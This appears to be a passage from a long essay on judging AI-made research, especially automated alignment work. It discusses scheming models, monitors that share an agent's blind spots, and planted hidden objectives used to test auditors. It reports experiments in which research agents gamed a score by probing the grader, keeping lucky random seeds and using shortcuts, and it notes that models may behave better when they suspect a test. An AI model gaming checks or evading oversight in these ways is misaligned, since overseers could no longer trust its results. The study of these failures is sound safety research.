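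When Huang and colleagues shuffled the data to destroy any real links, POPPER wrongly accepted 8 to 10 per cent of hypotheses, close to its target of 10. It performed about as well as nine human specialists on one set of problems, in roughly a tenth of the time. Without a third component of the system, which rejects irrelevant tests, the error rate rose to at least 30 per cent on two of the three sets of problems.

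These results are impressive, but they do not show that POPPER attacks hypotheses in the way Fa and Culjak want. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, the statement that there is no effect, and counts a refutation as support for the original claim. Shuffling the data also removes every real link, including misleading ones. The error rates therefore measure how often POPPER mistakes chance for an effect, but not how often it mistakes one cause for another, as it might if a third gene controlled both ZAP70 and the immune protein. Fa and Culjak make the related criticism that POPPER has so far only analysed existing data and has not run a physical experiment.

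AI systems may also need prompting to look for negative results. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of scientific studies and asked for hypotheses. None of the models proposed a null hypothesis unprompted, whereas human scientists did so more freely. Instructions seem able to change this, since the second vitamin D agent argued for no effect when asked to. It is harder to prompt an agent to think of a rival explanation that its training never suggested, and an adversary built on the same model as the proposer may miss the same explanations.

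Fa and Culjak expect the difficulty to be temporary because they think AI agents will soon control laboratories and run discriminating experiments themselves. Those experiments would supply the new measurements that POPPER lacks. But the same agent would then make the claim, design the experiment meant to refute it and run the instrument, so the claim might survive only because the agent overlooked the same thing when making the claim and when testing it. Adversarial experiments are most convincing when someone other than the claimant designs the test and takes the measurements, and when both sides have agreed beforehand which result would count against the claim.

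## Can AI-made research on AI safety be judged by its outcomes?

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is harder to judge by its outcomes than a new drug. People most want to know whether a very capable model will behave safely when it has a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers have no agreed instrument for measuring this, and some failures might appear only after a company has released the model.

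AI companies are nevertheless starting to hand this research to AI agents. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch how this might go. Today's agents help humans study the next model, and together they estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimated probability is high enough, the new model joins the research and helps assess its own successor.

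This plan has something in common with the experimenter's regress. People can trust the assessment of a new model only if they trust the agents that helped to assess it, and that trust rests on an earlier assessment. Unlike Weber's critics, the researchers have a starting point, because humans can assess the first agents largely by themselves. But a mistake at any stage can affect all the later ones.

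### Why nobody can measure the outcome directly

Researchers cannot safely put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they measure proxies, such as its answers in honesty tests or signals inside its network, and judge from these how it would behave elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically unreliable on questions like this. Of the four conditions for a good outcome check, the one about rivals is the hardest to meet here, because a safe model and a model that behaves well only in tests would give the same test results.

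The problem can arise even if the research agents aren't malicious. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may also be mistakes no human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test.

In most sciences, researchers eventually find such errors. Physicists took decades to give up the ether, but the delay did no great harm. If an AI model is dangerous, however, researchers might find the error only after the model has done serious harm.

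Someone also has to combine the evidence into one estimate. If agents with the same training and data produce ten reassuring results, those results may provide little more evidence than one would, as with readings from instruments that share the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the final estimate could therefore be badly wrong even if every result behind it is correct.

### Is checking easier than doing?

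Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so humans can leave most of the research to AI systems and concentrate on checking it. For example, people can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one.

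His most relevant example is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, by his estimate, and about 12 hours to review. Yet the committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also shows only that the reviewers have similar standards, and they could all miss the same error. Leike himself says only that evaluation is easier than generation when the task is to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

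His better argument is that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, humans would be in trouble even without AI, because a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. He also names exceptions. A malicious system could hide a flaw in training code by controlling the random numbers the code uses, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss the flaw. Code may also be much harder to check if it is too dangerous to run.

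John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the exceptions matter most. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares the humans to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense, or to tell a real expert from a confident fraud.

Wentworth imagines somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Researchers look inside the model, find no sign of deception, and trust the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question, so its answer had nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, and he stresses that the humans would not know they had made one, so they could not learn from it by trying again.

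He also disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces this intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check. Because NP is defined that way, it is not evidence that checking is easy for other problems.

Much of the disagreement arises from differences in what the judge has to find. If an AI system points out a flaw in a proof or a program, a researcher can usually check whether it is there, but if the system reports no flaws, the researcher has to search for something nobody has described. Leike's principle fits the first task well, and much everyday research consists of such tasks. A final safety assessment is closer to the second, so Wentworth's objection is stronger there.

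A critic commenting below Wentworth's essay argues, much as Leike does, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The critic suggests training an AI system to explain its answers as clearly as possible, but asks how anyone would know that the training had worked for alignment, where people cannot reliably check the explanations. Wentworth proposes that people learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding should help them catch some mistakes.

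### Their more recent views

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that he was more optimistic than ever. Over the course of 2025, Anthropic's models had come to behave much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. He called these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He also wrote that overseeing models whose actions people can no longer understand was still an unsolved problem, and that a good part of a year's work on hard tasks without clear answers had brought little progress.

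Leike thinks researchers can avoid facing that problem directly if they build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They could still read and understand its work, because it would be at a human level and in their own field. This is plausible for a single paper, but less so for thousands of results that an agent has already sifted and summarised. In April, Leike added that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. This brings him closer to Wentworth on how hard the problem is, though not on the prospects for solving it.

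Wentworth's position has not softened. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he argued in January 2025 that disaster would typically come from AI "slop", work that looks good but isn't, rather than from scheming.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith agrees that some alignment research is hard to judge, but thinks the difficulty depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by the methods people have for evaluating it:

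| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improved | Making a model cheat less often on its tasks |
| Normal science | Use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Working out how a future model might become dangerous |

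Carlsmith classes research by how it can be checked, not by the skill needed to produce it. Einstein's work on relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not class it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

He is fairly optimistic about normal science in alignment. Researchers can inspect a model's internals, change them and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer, which is better access than neuroscientists have to a brain. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people in fields such as philosophy often disagree for a very long time.

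Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can arrive at those results with the system's help. This would be a form of calibration, because it would test the method of judging against answers that specialists already trust. But he accepts that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, which have fewer trusted answers.

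He also accepts that the argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to turn varied experimental results into one estimate of risk. Experiments alone don't settle that estimate, so automating them still leaves a judgement to be made. Africa (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* AI can suggest precise versions of a vague worry, he writes, but people still have to judge whether a version captures the worry, and he doubts that this will change within 18 months.

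### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that belongs in the first row of Carlsmith's table. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for the future task of supervising AI systems smarter than people.

The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

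PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from the correct answers. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 per cent, the student's is 75 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

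The methods only partly carried over to new settings. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on programming. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set it up badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

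The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one, so it did not need the weak teacher.
- On the programming problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- Some changed their answer to a single question, resubmitted everything and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

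These tricks resemble Urania's narrow sensitivity peaks, which also exploited a gap in the scoring. Wen and colleagues included test questions from different sources to catch methods that suited only the training data, but in mathematics and programming some shortcuts worked on those questions too. They chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game. The agents could submit answers without limit even on that task, so the transfer tests are better evidence than the 0.97 result.

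PGR is also limited as a guide to the real problem, because calculating it requires the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had those answers and hid them from the agents, but people supervising a system smarter than themselves would not have them.

### Ten measurable failures

A follow-up in August dealt with some of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests without making the model less capable.

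The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method closed on each test, and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90 per cent of the distance on one test and 10 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 50 per cent but the geometric mean is 30 per cent. An agent therefore gains little by doing well on one test and neglecting the rest. The best methods closed 82 per cent of the distance for deception but only 26 per cent for flattery.

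Each fault also had a test that the agents never saw, and the leading method improved the score on that test for all ten faults. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in almost all of the automated audits. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the tests the agents were trying to improve. When the researchers let agents optimise for only one test, the result did not carry over.

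The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 human researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so an agent and its monitor might have overlooked the same thing. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

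In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising that score directly, so the result is less convincing than a gain on an unseen test.

All of this work concerns faults that people already know how to measure. The agents work by improving a test score, so they cannot work this way on a dangerous fault that has no test. Chen and colleagues call their tests "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

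### Planting a flaw to test the auditors

Researchers can test their audits by training a model to have a flaw and seeing whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others. It had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

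Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour without knowing about the objective or the training. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal signals and prompting it in unusual ways. The fourth team, which could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

A planted flaw can be interpreted as a surrogate signal, though Marks and colleagues don't make this comparison. Physicists knew the energy of the pushes they gave their bars, and the people who plant a flaw know what it is, so both groups can count how often the instrument misses the signal. The auditors are part of the instrument, as the scientists were when LIGO's leaders secretly added false signals.

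Collins's objection to calibration applies here too. A planted flaw may differ from an accidental one, just as the push used to calibrate a detector may differ from a gravitational wave. In this study, the training data included documents describing the errors that the model learned to exploit. With an accidental flaw, the data might contain no such documents, and a team that relied on searching it could do much worse. Bowkis and colleagues likewise count experiments on deliberately flawed models among the proxies whose relevance somebody has to judge.

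Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms catches 90 per cent of planted flaws. If it catches natural flaws equally often, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 4 per cent. But if there is an even chance that the audit catches only 20 per cent of natural flaws rather than 90, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 16 per cent, which is still useful but much less reassuring.

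Failing to find a planted flaw is easier to interpret. If auditors miss one that is no harder to find than a natural flaw would be, they have good reason to distrust any audit by the same method that finds no flaws. The fourth team's failure is a reason for caution about audits that rely on questioning a model, though one team's result on one model cannot show how often such audits fail.

Researchers could make the surrogate more realistic by planting many kinds of flaw in different ways. They could also give auditors old models whose flaws arose by accident and were discovered later. Leike mentions several such flaws, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on programming tests. But auditors can be tested this way only on flaws that somebody has already found, and the flaws that matter most for a safety assessment may be harder to detect.

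People can calibrate the judges of AI-made research in the same way. Leike proposed in 2022 that researchers deliberately make some of a model's answers worse and measure how well human evaluators notice. Researchers could use such planted errors to test whether reviewers are careful and whether AI assistance helps them. But reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones, if Bowkis and colleagues are right that training leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to see.

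A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the test's readings harder to interpret.
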